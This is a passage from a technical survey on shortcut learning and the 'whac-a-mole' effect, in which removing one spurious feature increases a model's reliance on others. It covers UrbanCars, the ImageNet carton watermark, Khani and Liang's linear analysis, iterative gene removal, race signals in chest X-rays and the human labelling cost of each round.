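However, the gap for the hardest images, those with both cues unusual, shrank in all eight of these runs. Whether the trade-off was worthwhile depends on the method and on the mix of images the model is used on. On a test set with equal numbers of all four kinds, the figures imply that group DRO with background labels would average between 74% and 75%, about the same as standard training, while domain-independent training with the same labels would average about 83%. But when the four kinds appear in the same proportions as in training,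 images where only the object is unusual are 19 times as common as images with both cues unusual, and all eight runs had slightly lower accuracy than standard training.

With labels for both shortcuts, domain-independent training largely solved the problem, but its ordinary accuracy fell by 8.6 points. Subsampling also left only small gaps, but its accuracy fell to 71.1%, probably because so few images remained. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, rebuilt the dataset with 4,000 training images per class. Only ten images in each class have unusual values for both cues, so subsampling to eight equal groups leaves about 80 images. A third shortcut of the same strength would leave about one image in the whole training set with unusual values for all three cues. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) makes the same objection to group-based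 methods in general, that each added shortcut divides the rare groups further.

### Guessing the labels

Some methods try to infer shortcut labels from the mistakes of a partly trained network. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network briefly, finds the training images it gets wrong, and gives those images more weight in a second training run. If the first network has learned only the background, it mainly misclassifies images with unusual backgrounds.

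Methods that use an early network to correct for shortcuts fail on UrbanCars because the network learns the two shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the training data, its predictions matched the type of background in 82.6% of validation images and the type of object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. JTT with a one-pass network cut the accuracy gap for images with unusual backgrounds to 8.1 points but raised the gap for images with unusual objects to 13.3. With a two-pass network, it cut the object gap to 5.3 but raised the background gap to 23.3. EIIL, which uses an early network to divide the data into contrasting environments, showed the same reversal. All four runs reduced the gap for images with both cues unusual, but it stayed above 40 points.

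*Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) also found that networks trained in the standard way learned the background first. They then learned the object (the second shortcut) and the car's body type (the core feature) at about the same time, so a network's mistakes early in training could not cleanly separate the two.

General-purpose training techniques had mixed results. CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, increased the background gap to 45.0 points and the gap when both cues were unusual to 86.5. The penalty on large outputs that Pezeshki and colleagues proposed to counter gradient starvation reduced the object gap to 3.6 and the gap when both cues were unusual to 36.1, but left the background gap at 15.0.

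### The watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. Many ImageNet training photographs of cartons have a faint watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory. None of the carton photographs in the validation set have one, and a standard ResNet-50 classified 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% across all classes.

To measure the effect, they put a transparent watermark on every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W. The ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across all the models they tested, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, was also 12 to 16 points more accurate on cartons when the watermark was present. Public web datasets of the kind used to train it also contain watermarked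 cartons.

The researchers then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images altered to disrupt one shortcut at a time. Randomly adding watermarks during training reduced the overall accuracy drop caused by the watermark from 25.4 to 5.8 points. Changing the images' artistic style, which disrupts texture, made the network somewhat less dependent on texture. But it also made the network more dependent on the watermark, which now raised carton accuracy by 36 points, compared with 30 before. Changing the backgrounds also increased dependence on the watermark.

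This is weaker evidence than the UrbanCars results. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the rise from 30 to 36 points is a difference of three images. Across all classes, the drop in accuracy caused by the watermark barely changed, from 25.4 points to 25.9 with the style changes and 25.0 with the background changes.

### The Last Layer Ensemble

Altering images to break one shortcut can make another more prominent. For example, changing an image's style can make a watermark easier to see. Li and colleagues therefore propose the Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate last layer for each kind of alteration, and one more for unaltered images, on a shared network. Another classifier learns to recognise the kind of alteration, and its output for a new image sets the weight of each last layer's prediction.

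On UrbanCars, this reduced the three gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with 96.7% ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, it reduced reliance on the watermark, texture and background together. Replacing the learned weights with a simple average increased the overall loss due to the watermark from 6.2 to 17.8 points.

The method needs no shortcut labels for individual images, but its users must know how many shortcuts there are and what type each one is, and they must have a way to alter each one. For UrbanCars, Li and colleagues could swap backgrounds and objects between the two classes, but they could not have done this for a shortcut they had not found.

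### How the remaining feature gains weight

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) uses linear regression to show how removing one spurious feature can increase a model's reliance on another. In this setup, the core features fully determine both the answer and the spurious features, so the spurious features add no information. Because there are fewer training examples than core features, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. The model uses the set with the smallest sum of squares, which gradient descent tends to find in such problems.

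Their example has three core features, two spurious features and one training example:

- true rule: y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃
- spurious features: s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃
- training example: z = (1, 0, 0), so s₁ = 1, s₂ = 1 and y = 2

The training example contains no information about z₂ or z₃, which are both zero. To fit it, the weights on z₁, s₁ and s₂ must add up to 2. Putting the full weight on z₁ gives a sum of squared weights of 4, while dividing it equally gives 3 × (2/3)² = 4/3. The model therefore gives each input a weight of 2/3. If s₂ is removed, the solution with the smallest sum of squares gives z₁ and s₁ a weight of 1 each. Removing s₂ therefore raises the weight on s₁ by half.

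Substituting the definitions of s₁ and s₂ shows what each model predicts on new data. With both spurious features, the prediction is

(2/3)z₁ + (2/3)(z₁ − 3z₂) + (2/3)(z₁ − 3z₃) = 2z₁ − 2z₂ − 2z₃.

The correct weights are (2, 2, 2), so the model's weights on z₂ and z₃ are each off by 4. If the core features in the test data are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared error is 4² + 4² = 32.

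| Spurious features in the model | Weights on z₁, z₂, z₃ | Error from z₂ | Error from z₃ | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ and s₂ | 2, −2, −2 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| s₁ only | 2, −3, 0 | 25 | 4 | 29 |
| Neither | 2, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Removing s₂ slightly reduces the total error but makes the model worse on data where z₂ varies a lot. If the variance of z₂ is more than a third larger than that of z₃, the total error rises instead. Removing both spurious features is much better than removing one, whatever the variances.

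For two spurious features, Khani and Liang's general formula for the weight on s₁ is

w₁ = (a − w₂c)/(1 + b),

where a measures how closely s₁ follows the answer in the training data, b measures the size of s₁, and c measures how closely the two spurious features follow each other. In the example, a is 2 and b and c are both 1. With w₂ = 2/3, the formula gives w₁ = 2/3, and without s₂ it gives w₁ = 1. Reliance on s₁ therefore increases when the two features overlap in the training data and s₂ was doing part of the same work. If c is zero, removing s₂ leaves w₁ unchanged.

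### When removal raises the error

Even with a single spurious feature, removal can make predictions worse. Suppose y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, s = z₁ + αz₂, and the only training example is again one where z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0. The model that uses s gives z₁ and s a weight of 1 each, which amounts to a weight of α on z₂. The model without s gives z₂ a weight of 0. The correct weight is 2, so removing s increases the error whenever α is between 0 and 4. If α is 2, using s results in the correct weight on z₂, even though z₂ never varied in training.

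In general, Khani and Liang show that removal raises the error exactly when

w²B < 2wA.

Here w is the weight on the spurious feature. A measures how well the spurious feature agrees with the answer in directions that the training data did not cover, and B measures the spurious feature's own size in those directions. Both count a direction more heavily if the test data vary more along it. With θ and β as the true weights for the answer and the spurious feature, Π as the projection onto the directions covered in training, and Σ as the covariance of the test data, they are

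A = βᵀ(I − Π)Σ(I − Π)θ and B = βᵀ(I − Π)Σ(I − Π)β.

In the example, w is 1, A is 2α and B is α², which again gives a range from 0 to 4.

The condition depends on the core features in both the training and test data, so a team can't check it by looking only at how the spurious feature relates to the answer. Khani and Liang prove that removing the spurious feature can raise the error even if that feature and the answer are independent in both datasets. But removal always lowers the worst-case error, which is the error when the spurious feature takes its most damaging value for each example. A team that expects the correlation to stop holding may therefore accept some loss of average accuracy.

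### Lipstick, earrings and toxic comments

Khani and Liang tested these ideas on photographs of celebrities. They trained a small neural network on 1,000 labelled photographs to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. The spurious feature was a separate input indicating whether the person wore earrings. They averaged the results over 50 runs. The last column shows a remedy that uses unlabelled photographs.

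| Group | Share of people | Accuracy with earrings input | Accuracy without it | With self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| **Everyone** | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Removing the input lowered performance by one point on average. Performance improved for people who wore only one of the two and worsened for the rest. The earrings were still visible in the photographs, so removing the explicit input did not erase the information.

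When a second spurious feature, hair colour, was removed, accuracy on people with earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. Worst-case accuracy, with the earrings input set to its most damaging value, fell from 68.5% to 66.7%. Both changes are in the direction the linear model predicts but are much smaller than those in UrbanCars.

In the toxic comment task, the spurious features were 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "black". Replacing them with a neutral token lowered average accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0% but made accuracy more even across the terms. The largest difference in accuracy between terms fell from 20.5 to 1.8 points among non-toxic comments and from 70.1 to 28.4 points among toxic ones. Accuracy changed most for comments containing "gay", rising by 19 points on non-toxic comments and falling by 40 on toxic ones.

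The remedy, robust self-training, has three steps:

1. Train a model with the spurious feature.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled examples.
3. Train a second model on the original and newly labelled examples, without the spurious feature.

In the linear setting, with enough unlabelled data, the second model makes the same predictions as the first without the spurious feature as an input, so it also copies the first model's mistakes. In the example with s₁ and s₂, it would keep the wrong weights of −2 on z₂ and z₃. The neural network did better than this theory suggests. It recovered most of the lost average accuracy and kept most of the gain for people who wore only earrings. Self-training helped less on the toxic comments. Khani and Liang attribute part of the remaining loss to biased labels, such as a comment marked toxic for saying that a user is gay.

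### More reliance or less support

The gap can widen without the model giving the remaining shortcut more weight. Alavi analyses a logistic regression with unlimited data, in which the core feature and each shortcut contribute separately to a score, and the model is right when the score is positive. A feature that is right with probability p adds log(p/(1 − p)) to the score when it is right and subtracts the same amount when it is wrong.

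Suppose the core feature is right 90% of the time, so it contributes 2.2. The background and object are each right 95% of the time, so each contributes 2.9. The table shows the scores for images whose core feature indicates the correct class.

| Image | Score with both shortcuts | Score after removing the background |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues usual | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| Background unusual | 2.2 | 5.1 |
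| Object unusual | 2.2 | −0.7 |
| Both unusual | −3.7 | −0.7 |

The model now misclassifies images with an unusual object, which it used to classify correctly. Its weight on the object is unchanged, but the background no longer cancels out the misleading object. The score for images where both cues are unusual improves. Alavi proves that in this model removing a shortcut can never lower worst-group accuracy, although it can lower the accuracy of other groups. Most of the one-label runs on UrbanCars show the same pattern.

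The lost-support explanation differs from Khani and Liang's example, where the weight itself rises because the data are scarce. Both effects could occur in a deep network, and the gaps Li and colleagues measured can't be used to tell them apart. Alavi tested the lost-support explanation on photographs of cats and dogs with four planted shortcuts (a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint pattern). Each shortcut predicted the correct label 95% of the time. Alavi removed a shortcut by setting it at random in every training image, and tested all 16 combinations of removed and remaining shortcuts.

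Removing a shortcut that favored the correct answer, while another still favored a wrong one, lowered accuracy by an average of 32.7 points. Of the statistically significant changes in group accuracy, 97.6% were in the predicted direction. Their sizes were predicted by subtracting the removed shortcut's measured effect from each image's score, and these predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual changes. This suggests that losing the shortcut's support accounts for much of the effect, at least in this dataset. Contrary to the prediction of no change, further removals lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on images whose misleading shortcuts had all been removed. Alavi attributes this to a weak core feature, which left the network dependent on the remaining shortcuts to classify some images correctly.

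### Where the result has held

Alavi found the same pattern in a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark. Removing the background shortcut lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Removing the watermark shortcut lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. These losses were small compared with the gains in worst-group accuracy, which rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background shortcut removed, 85.8% with the watermark shortcut removed, and 98.2% with both removed.

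On the rebuilt UrbanCars, standard training left gaps of 8.3, 10.1 and 61.4 points, similar to the original results. JTT again nearly closed the background gap but widened the object gap, this time to 16.4 points. Last-layer retraining with labels for both shortcuts did much better than before, with no gap above 4.8 points. This is probably due in large part to Alavi retraining the layer on held-out images with all eight groups equally represented.

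In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) created images with a photograph above a coloured digit or item of clothing. The type of lower image and its colour were both spurious features, but the methods being tested received labels only for the type. A model that was robust to the labelled feature was not necessarily robust to both, and methods that used less of the label information did better overall.

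*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra et al., 2026) reports a more severe failure on UrbanCars. A linear classifier trained on activations from an unmodified CLIP reached 38.7% worst-group accuracy. Three methods that use a language model to generate candidate spurious features, then remove the corresponding directions from the activations, lowered it to between 3.2% and 11.3%. Giving two of the methods the actual spurious features raised it to 17.7% and 21.0%, still well below 38.7%.

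Mertia and colleagues link this to the whac-a-mole effect because the background and object directions overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.58. But the method with the lowest score also reduced overall accuracy from 81.2% to 61.5%, which a simple shift from one shortcut to the other would not explain. The method probably also removed information about the cars, as the researchers also suggest.

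For social biases in language models, the evidence of such trade-offs is mixed. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that reducing one bias often made another worse, and sometimes made the model less coherent. *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2024) tested gender, racial and religious bias and found that reducing one mostly reduced the others too, with gender as an exception. Training against all three at once worked best. Unlike the independent cues in UrbanCars, social biases may overlap so that one correction helps with several.

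Current language models can also be misled more by several shortcuts that favor the same answer than by a single shortcut. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) inserted several known biases into each example of a natural language inference test, and the models did significantly worse than on a test with one bias. This resembles the large drop on UrbanCars images with two misleading cues, although the study did not test what happens after a feature is removed.

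### Removing several shortcuts together

A team that knows all the shortcuts can treat them together. *Inference-Time Rule Eraser* (2024) trains one correction for the background and one for the object in UrbanCars, then merges them, which significantly reduces both biases. *BAdd* (2024) also handles several known biases and reports that most of the compared methods struggled with both UrbanCars biases.

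Other methods try to do this without labels. Sebra ranks training images by how early the network learns them, and drops each image once it is learned so that the network can learn other features later. It then uses the ranking to train a new model. Kappiyath and colleagues report that this raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 33.2% to 73.8%, close to the 75.7% that group DRO reached with labels for both shortcuts. In Alavi's later test, Sebra reached 60.3%, but results varied widely between runs, and its average object gap was wider than with standard training.

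Mertia and colleagues look for pairs of images from different classes that CLIP represents as very similar. In UrbanCars, 94.8% of the selected pairs shared a background type, an object type or both, compared with 18.1% of all pairs from different classes. Learning a linear transformation that moves the selected pairs apart raised worst-group accuracy to 81.2%, compared with 61.3% for the best competing method.

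Alavi's own method, PEEL, tests which edits change a network's predictions, checks that those edits preserve the right answer, and retrains on edited images. With exact edits to the background and object, it reached 94.1% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, compared with 20.0% for standard training. A version that used a language model to propose the edits and an image generator to make them reached 72.0%. The generator was the weak point, because only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background across the datasets tested.

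Bad edits are especially harmful when some shortcuts remain. In the Waterbirds test with a watermark, Alavi removed only the background shortcut and deliberately swapped the bird in 5% of the edited images without changing the label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

A team may not need to remove every shortcut. In Alavi's logistic model, the core feature only has to outweigh the remaining shortcuts combined. A core feature that is right 90% of the time contributes 2.2 to the score, while a shortcut that is right 70% of the time contributes about 0.85. The model would get every group right with two such shortcuts left in the data, but three would outweigh the core feature. In a test with eight shortcuts, robustness to the removed ones did not carry over to the rest. After Alavi removed four, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only the other four could mislead the model.

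## What happens when removal is repeated many times

The removal cycle is certain to end only when a dataset has no predictive features left. How long that takes depends on how many features carry the same information. In the few experiments that have measured it, the number of rounds ranged from two to about forty.

### Forty sets of genes

The clearest measurement comes from a genetics study, *Iterative feature removal yields highly discriminative pathways* (O'Hara, Wang and colleagues, 2013). The researchers trained a classifier on gene activity, deleted every gene it used, and trained it again on the rest. Their influenza data covered 12,023 genes, and the task was to distinguish people who became ill after exposure to the virus from people who stayed healthy. The training set had 51 blood samples from 17 people exposed to one strain, and the test set had 57 samples from 19 people exposed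 to another.

The classifier was a sparse support vector machine, a linear model that gives most genes a weight of zero. It solves

minimise Σⱼ |wⱼ| + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

where wⱼ is the weight on gene j, ξᵢ measures how badly the model misses on sample i, and C balances the two terms. If two genes rise and fall together, the model tends to use one and ignore the other. The ignored gene is then available as a substitute in a later round.

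Each round removed about 30 genes. On the influenza dataset, about 40 successive sets, some 1,200 genes in total, predicted about equally well. On the lung cancer dataset, where the task was to distinguish two kinds of tumour, about 30 sets did. Accuracy also lasted for at least 20 rounds on the prostate cancer and lymphoma datasets.

These genes were genuine signals of infection, so the study shows redundancy rather than spurious correlation. An infection changes the activity of many genes at once. When O'Hara and colleagues grouped the influenza genes by biological pathway, classifiers that each used a single pathway scored between 82.5% and 93.0%. But shortcuts can be redundant too. If the 1,200 genes had instead reflected which laboratory processed the blood, a team could have removed genes for 39 rounds and still had a classifier that detected the laboratory.

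Ranking features by their individual strength would not reliably find them all. The best pair of pathways classified all 57 test samples correctly with 17 genes, only five of which were among the 500 best individual predictors. The 17 best individual predictors classified 89.5% correctly. The perfect score is somewhat inflated because O'Hara and colleagues picked the best of 66 pairs using the same test samples, but it shows that genes with little predictive power alone can predict well together.

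### Find another explanation

The loop that Ross and colleagues built for neural networks, called find-another-explanation, uses their gradient penalty instead of deleting inputs. In each round k, it trains a network and then extends the mask A, which marks the penalised inputs:

- start: A₀ = 0, so the first network has no penalty
- train: θₖ = the weights that minimise L(θ, X, y, Aₖ)
- extend: Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ ∪ M_c[gradients of network θₖ]

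L is the loss including the penalty, X the inputs and y the labels. M_c marks every input whose gradient is at least c times the largest one. If c is 0.67 and three inputs have gradients of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, it marks the first two, because 0.7 is 78% of 0.9 and 0.3 is 33%. The symbol ∪ means inputs marked in earlier rounds stay marked. The loop stops if accuracy falls, if the explanations don't change, or if they change only under a much larger penalty.

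In the toy set of five-by-five-pixel colour images, there were no rules left to find after two rounds. In one class, the four corners share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In the other class, neither is true. The first network used the corners and the second used the top row. In the third round, Ross and colleagues had to make the penalty a thousand times larger, which could by itself have lowered accuracy to chance, so they put more weight on the explanations having stopped changing.

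On three more realistic datasets, the loop did not run out so clearly:

- **Iris-Cancer** combines breast cancer records with measurements of iris flowers, so that the type of flower predicts the diagnosis. The first network relied heavily on the flowers, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 81% without them. Later networks relied on them less and did better on test data without them.
- **Decoy MNIST** is the set of digits with grey swatches. One round of penalties was enough to restore normal accuracy, even though nobody had marked the swatches, but by the last round the network had begun to use the swatches again on some images.
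- **20 Newsgroups** asks whether a post came from a forum on atheism or on Christianity. The most influential words changed from round to round but mostly remained plausible. Training accuracy stayed mostly high, while test accuracy was unstable.

Reliance on the swatches probably returned because the loop had by then penalised the digits' pixels too, so the network no longer had an alternative with a smaller penalty. The best network came from the middle of the sequence, and a team that kept the last one would have ended up with the shortcut again.

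### Patient race in X-rays

Another way to test for redundancy is to degrade the input in many ways and check whether a network can still detect the feature. Each test starts from the original images, so the removals don't accumulate, but the tests show how much information one removal can leave behind.

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists generally consider almost impossible. On chest X-rays, the area under the ROC curve was between 0.91 and 0.99, even on images from other hospitals. A diagnostic model could use this information as a shortcut if race and diagnosis were correlated in its training data.

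The table shows what happened when the researchers altered the X-rays. Most figures come from the study's preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), but those for noise, blur and masking come from the published version. Ranges cover different racial groups, parts of the image or, in the row on the brightest areas, two datasets.

| Change to the X-ray | Network retrained on changed images? | AUC |
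|---|---|---|
| Shrunk to 160×160 pixels | Yes | 0.95–0.96 |
| Shrunk to 32×32 pixels | Yes | 0.78–0.79 |
| Shrunk to 4×4 pixels | Yes | 0.63–0.66 |
| Only a band of coarse detail kept | Yes | 0.86 |
| Only a band of fine detail kept | Yes | 0.84 |
| One ninth of the image blanked out | Yes | 0.90–0.91 |
| Only one ninth of the image kept | Yes | 0.60–0.88 |
| Brightest areas, such as bone, flattened | Yes | 0.94–0.96 |
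| Noise added | No | 0.74–0.80 |
| Image blurred | No | 0.64–0.72 |
| Most influential regions masked | No | 0.67 or more |

No single part of the image or level of detail was essential. Networks still did well on filtered images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays. The last three rows probably understate how much information remained, because those networks had never trained on images altered that way.

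Gichoya and colleagues conclude that removing racial information from medical images could be impossible. Banerjee and colleagues add that only extreme degradation of the images reduced the networks' ability to detect race, and that this would probably ruin them for diagnosis. Both versions of the paper recommend checking models for racial bias and training them to equalise outcomes across groups.

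However, a network can contain information about race without using it in a diagnosis. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, froze it and trained a new last layer to predict race. The new layer's AUC was between 0.80 and 0.86, which shows that the frozen network contained information about race, but not that its diagnoses depended on it.

The source of the signal is also uncertain. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body size together gave at most 0.65. But when Gichoya and colleagues trained an image model on data with equal disease distributions, its AUC was only 0.75, so disease may matter more than the earlier figures suggest. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports weaker predictions of race from ultrasound videos of the heart. Those predictions did not generalise well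 between hospitals and seemed to come from other characteristics that differ between racial groups. If that is also true of X-rays, removing the signal would mean finding and removing each of those characteristics.

### The source of a photograph

Ordinary photographs can also carry a signal in many forms. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, trained networks to identify which of three large web collections an image came from. They trained a new network for each transformation of the images, using a million images from each collection. Random guessing would be correct 33.3% of the time.

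| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only | 79.2% |
| Photograph compressed and rebuilt by another network | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each pixel from the camera | 73.1% |
| Coarse structure only | 70.4% |
| Map of object types, such as sky or wall | 69.8% |
| One-sentence description, written by a language model | 63.8% |
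| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour only | 48.5% |

Some of these signals overlap. Giving a network both the outlines and the boxes was no better than giving it the outlines alone. Other signals complement each other. Boxes and shuffled pixels together gave 68.9%, several points more than either alone. The collections differ in subject matter as well as technical quality. One has darker images and more outdoor scenes with people, and another has many product pictures and digital graphics.

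A classifier trained on positive examples from one collection and negative examples from another could identify the source instead of the intended feature. Correcting the colours or blurring the fine detail would leave it many other ways to do so. Replacing the photographs with artificial ones might not help either. When Zeng and colleagues trained a separate image generator on each of their collections, a network could tell the generators' outputs apart with 77.6% accuracy.

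### Camera traces

Cameras and image software leave traces that people usually can't see. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 vision encoders, which are networks that turn images into lists of numbers. They froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on its output. With the best encoders, the classifier could identify the level of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing with over 80% accuracy, where guessing would score 17%, 33% and 33%. With 95% of each image masked, the classifier could still identify the camera's manufacturer more than 30% of the time for some encoders, compared with 11% by chance.

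These traces can affect what an encoder treats as similar. In one test, encoders had to find a second photograph of the same scene taken with a different type of camera. Some were almost perfect when the wrong options also came from the other type of camera, but found the right photograph less than 85% of the time when the wrong options came from the same type of camera as the original.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to correlations in the training data. For example, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. They also found that removing one trace can weaken others. When they added a small layer to several trained encoders and trained it to hide the JPEG settings, the encoders also became less sensitive to other traces, such as resizing and camera type. The encoders' accuracy at recognising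 objects stayed the same or improved slightly.

They point out that this contradicts the whac-a-mole result of Li and colleagues. The results probably differ because compression, resizing and camera type all affect an image's fine detail, whereas the background and the object in UrbanCars were independent. In another experiment that supports this explanation, Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on images whose JPEG settings predicted the class, and it also became better at detecting resizing and camera manufacturer. However, their measures of sensitivity cover only traces of this kind, so could have missed an increase in reliance on visible features such as backgrounds.

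### Deciding when to stop

A drop in accuracy can mean either that the shortcuts are gone and the cycle is finished, or that the team has removed the core feature. The table shows two imaginary bird datasets. Each network uses only the strongest remaining feature, which the team then removes. "New conditions" means test data in which the background and a watermark no longer predict the bird.

| Round | Accuracy on familiar data | Dataset A: feature used | A in new conditions | Dataset B: feature used | B in new conditions |
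|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Background | 50% | Bird's shape | 95% |
| 2 | 95% | Watermark | 50% | Background | 50% |
| 3 | 90% | Bird's shape | 90% | Watermark | 50% |

Accuracy on familiar data is the same in the two cases. In dataset A, accuracy falls because the network has started to use the bird, so the team should keep the third network. In dataset B, the team removed the bird's shape after the first round and should have kept the first network. A rule that keeps the last network before the drop would choose the second one, which is wrong in both cases.

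A person who approves each removal would not knowingly delete the bird's shape. But the removal method can damage this core feature by accident, as projection methods do when the core and spurious features are correlated.

Training accuracy is even less informative. In the influenza study, it stayed at 100% for about 200 rounds, although test accuracy began a steady decline after about 40. The study had only 51 training samples, and a linear classifier can usually separate that many perfectly using any 50 genes, even if the genes' values are random noise. Zeng and colleagues found something similar when they drew three sets of images at random from a single collection, so there was no real difference to learn. With 10,000 outline drawings per set, a network reached 100% accuracy on the training images but 33% on new ones.

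Test accuracy can mislead too. Near the end of the lung cancer experiment, it rose sharply because the classifier had begun to label almost every sample as the more common tumour, which made up 89% of the test set. Measuring accuracy separately for each tumour type would have revealed the problem. Test accuracy also varied a lot between rounds because the test sets were small, so O'Hara and colleagues used a rolling average and advised against stopping at a fixed threshold. None of these corrections would distinguish dataset A from dataset B, which requires either test data in which the shortcuts and the core feature predict different labels or a person who can tell which features the network is using.

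### What keeps the number of rounds small

The cycle can finish quickly if there are few spurious features, they have few substitutes, and the core feature is easy to learn. Suppose three shortcuts are stronger than the core feature and each exists in ten interchangeable versions. Removing one version at a time would take 30 rounds, while a method that removed all ten versions of a shortcut at once would take three. The camera results suggest that such methods are possible when the versions affect the same kind of detail. If the core feature were stronger than all three shortcuts, the network might not need any rounds.

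Decoy MNIST meets all three conditions. It has one planted shortcut in a known set of places, and the digits are easy to learn, so one round of removal was enough. Chest X-rays fail the second condition badly, since almost any part of the image can reveal a patient's race.

Ross and colleagues suggest using the number of different accurate models their loop finds as a rough measure of a dataset's redundancy. A team could run such a loop before labelling shortcuts. If the tenth model is as accurate as the first, removing features one at a time may take a very long time. However, the count includes models that rely on genuine features as well as spurious ones.

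## The human work in each round

In each round of the removal cycle, people look for candidate features, decide which are spurious, label examples and check the retrained model. Inspecting candidates can take very little time. Labelling is manageable for one feature but can take a very large amount of work for several at once.

### Inspecting candidates

The person who judged ImageNet components for Neuhaus and colleagues spent about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total for 60,000 images. That is roughly two and a half minutes for each spurious feature in the final list. A second person reviewed only the components the first had marked, so any spurious component the first missed stayed in the network unnoticed.

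Wang and colleagues paid crowd workers for the same kind of judgement. For each pair of a class and a neuron, five workers looked at 15 pictures and decided by majority whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. For 3,840 of the 5,000 pairs, 137 workers completed 19,200 tasks at $0.10 each, a total of $1,920. At their average pay of $8 an hour, that is 240 hours of work, and it yielded 468 spurious pairs at about $4 each. Wang and colleagues think one person with a good interface could do the job in 30 to 40 seconds per class.

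Both figures are low partly because software had already cut each class to five or ten candidates, and partly because most people can recognise everyday objects such as bird feeders. Fewer people are qualified to judge in specialised fields. Adebayo and colleagues, who tested explanations on hand X-rays, write that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately requires domain expertise.

### Labelling examples

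A team may know that bird feeders are a problem without knowing which photographs contain one. Neuhaus and colleagues considered relabelling the training images of every affected class and called it infeasible. It would have meant checking about 300,000 images, roughly 1,300 in each of 233 classes. Their alternative, SpuFix, needs no labels or retraining. It subtracts a spurious component's contribution from the class score whenever that contribution is positive.

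Last-layer retraining does use group labels, but it needs far fewer than group DRO. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) kept every example from the smallest validation group and cut the other groups to the same size. The table uses group sizes from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023).

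| Dataset | Training examples | Validation examples | Smallest validation group | One balanced subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 1,199 | 133 | 532 |
| Celebrity photographs | 162,770 | 19,867 | 182 | 728 |
| Natural language inference | 206,175 | 82,462 | 613 | 3,678 |
| Toxic comments | 269,038 | 45,180 | 2,111 | 8,444 |

The work is greater than the last column shows. A balanced subset of the celebrity photographs has only 728 images, but 182 of them must show blond men, who make up less than 1% of the validation set. Even if hair colour is already labelled, someone must check the gender of all 3,056 blond people to find those men.

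LaBonte and colleagues reduce the work by asking for labels only on examples where a fully trained network and an earlier version of it disagree. The method needed as few as 20 new ordinary class labels. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 93.0%, compared with 92.4% for last-layer retraining with group labels. On the celebrity photographs it was 83.9%, compared with 87.0% for that retraining. The method still used some group labels to choose its settings, though it worked about as well with 1% of them.

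Ross and colleagues needed only 50 to 1,000 masked examples on their toy dataset, but those numbers may not apply to photographs. The irrelevant pixels in the toy images were always in the four corners, so one mask worked for every image. In photographs, an annotator would have to outline each bird feeder separately.

### Rewriting examples

People can also rewrite examples so that the right answer changes. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to turn positive film reviews negative, and negative ones positive, while changing as little as possible. Whatever the worker leaves alone, such as the film's genre, then appears once with each label and predicts neither. One rewrite can therefore break many correlations, including ones nobody has identified.

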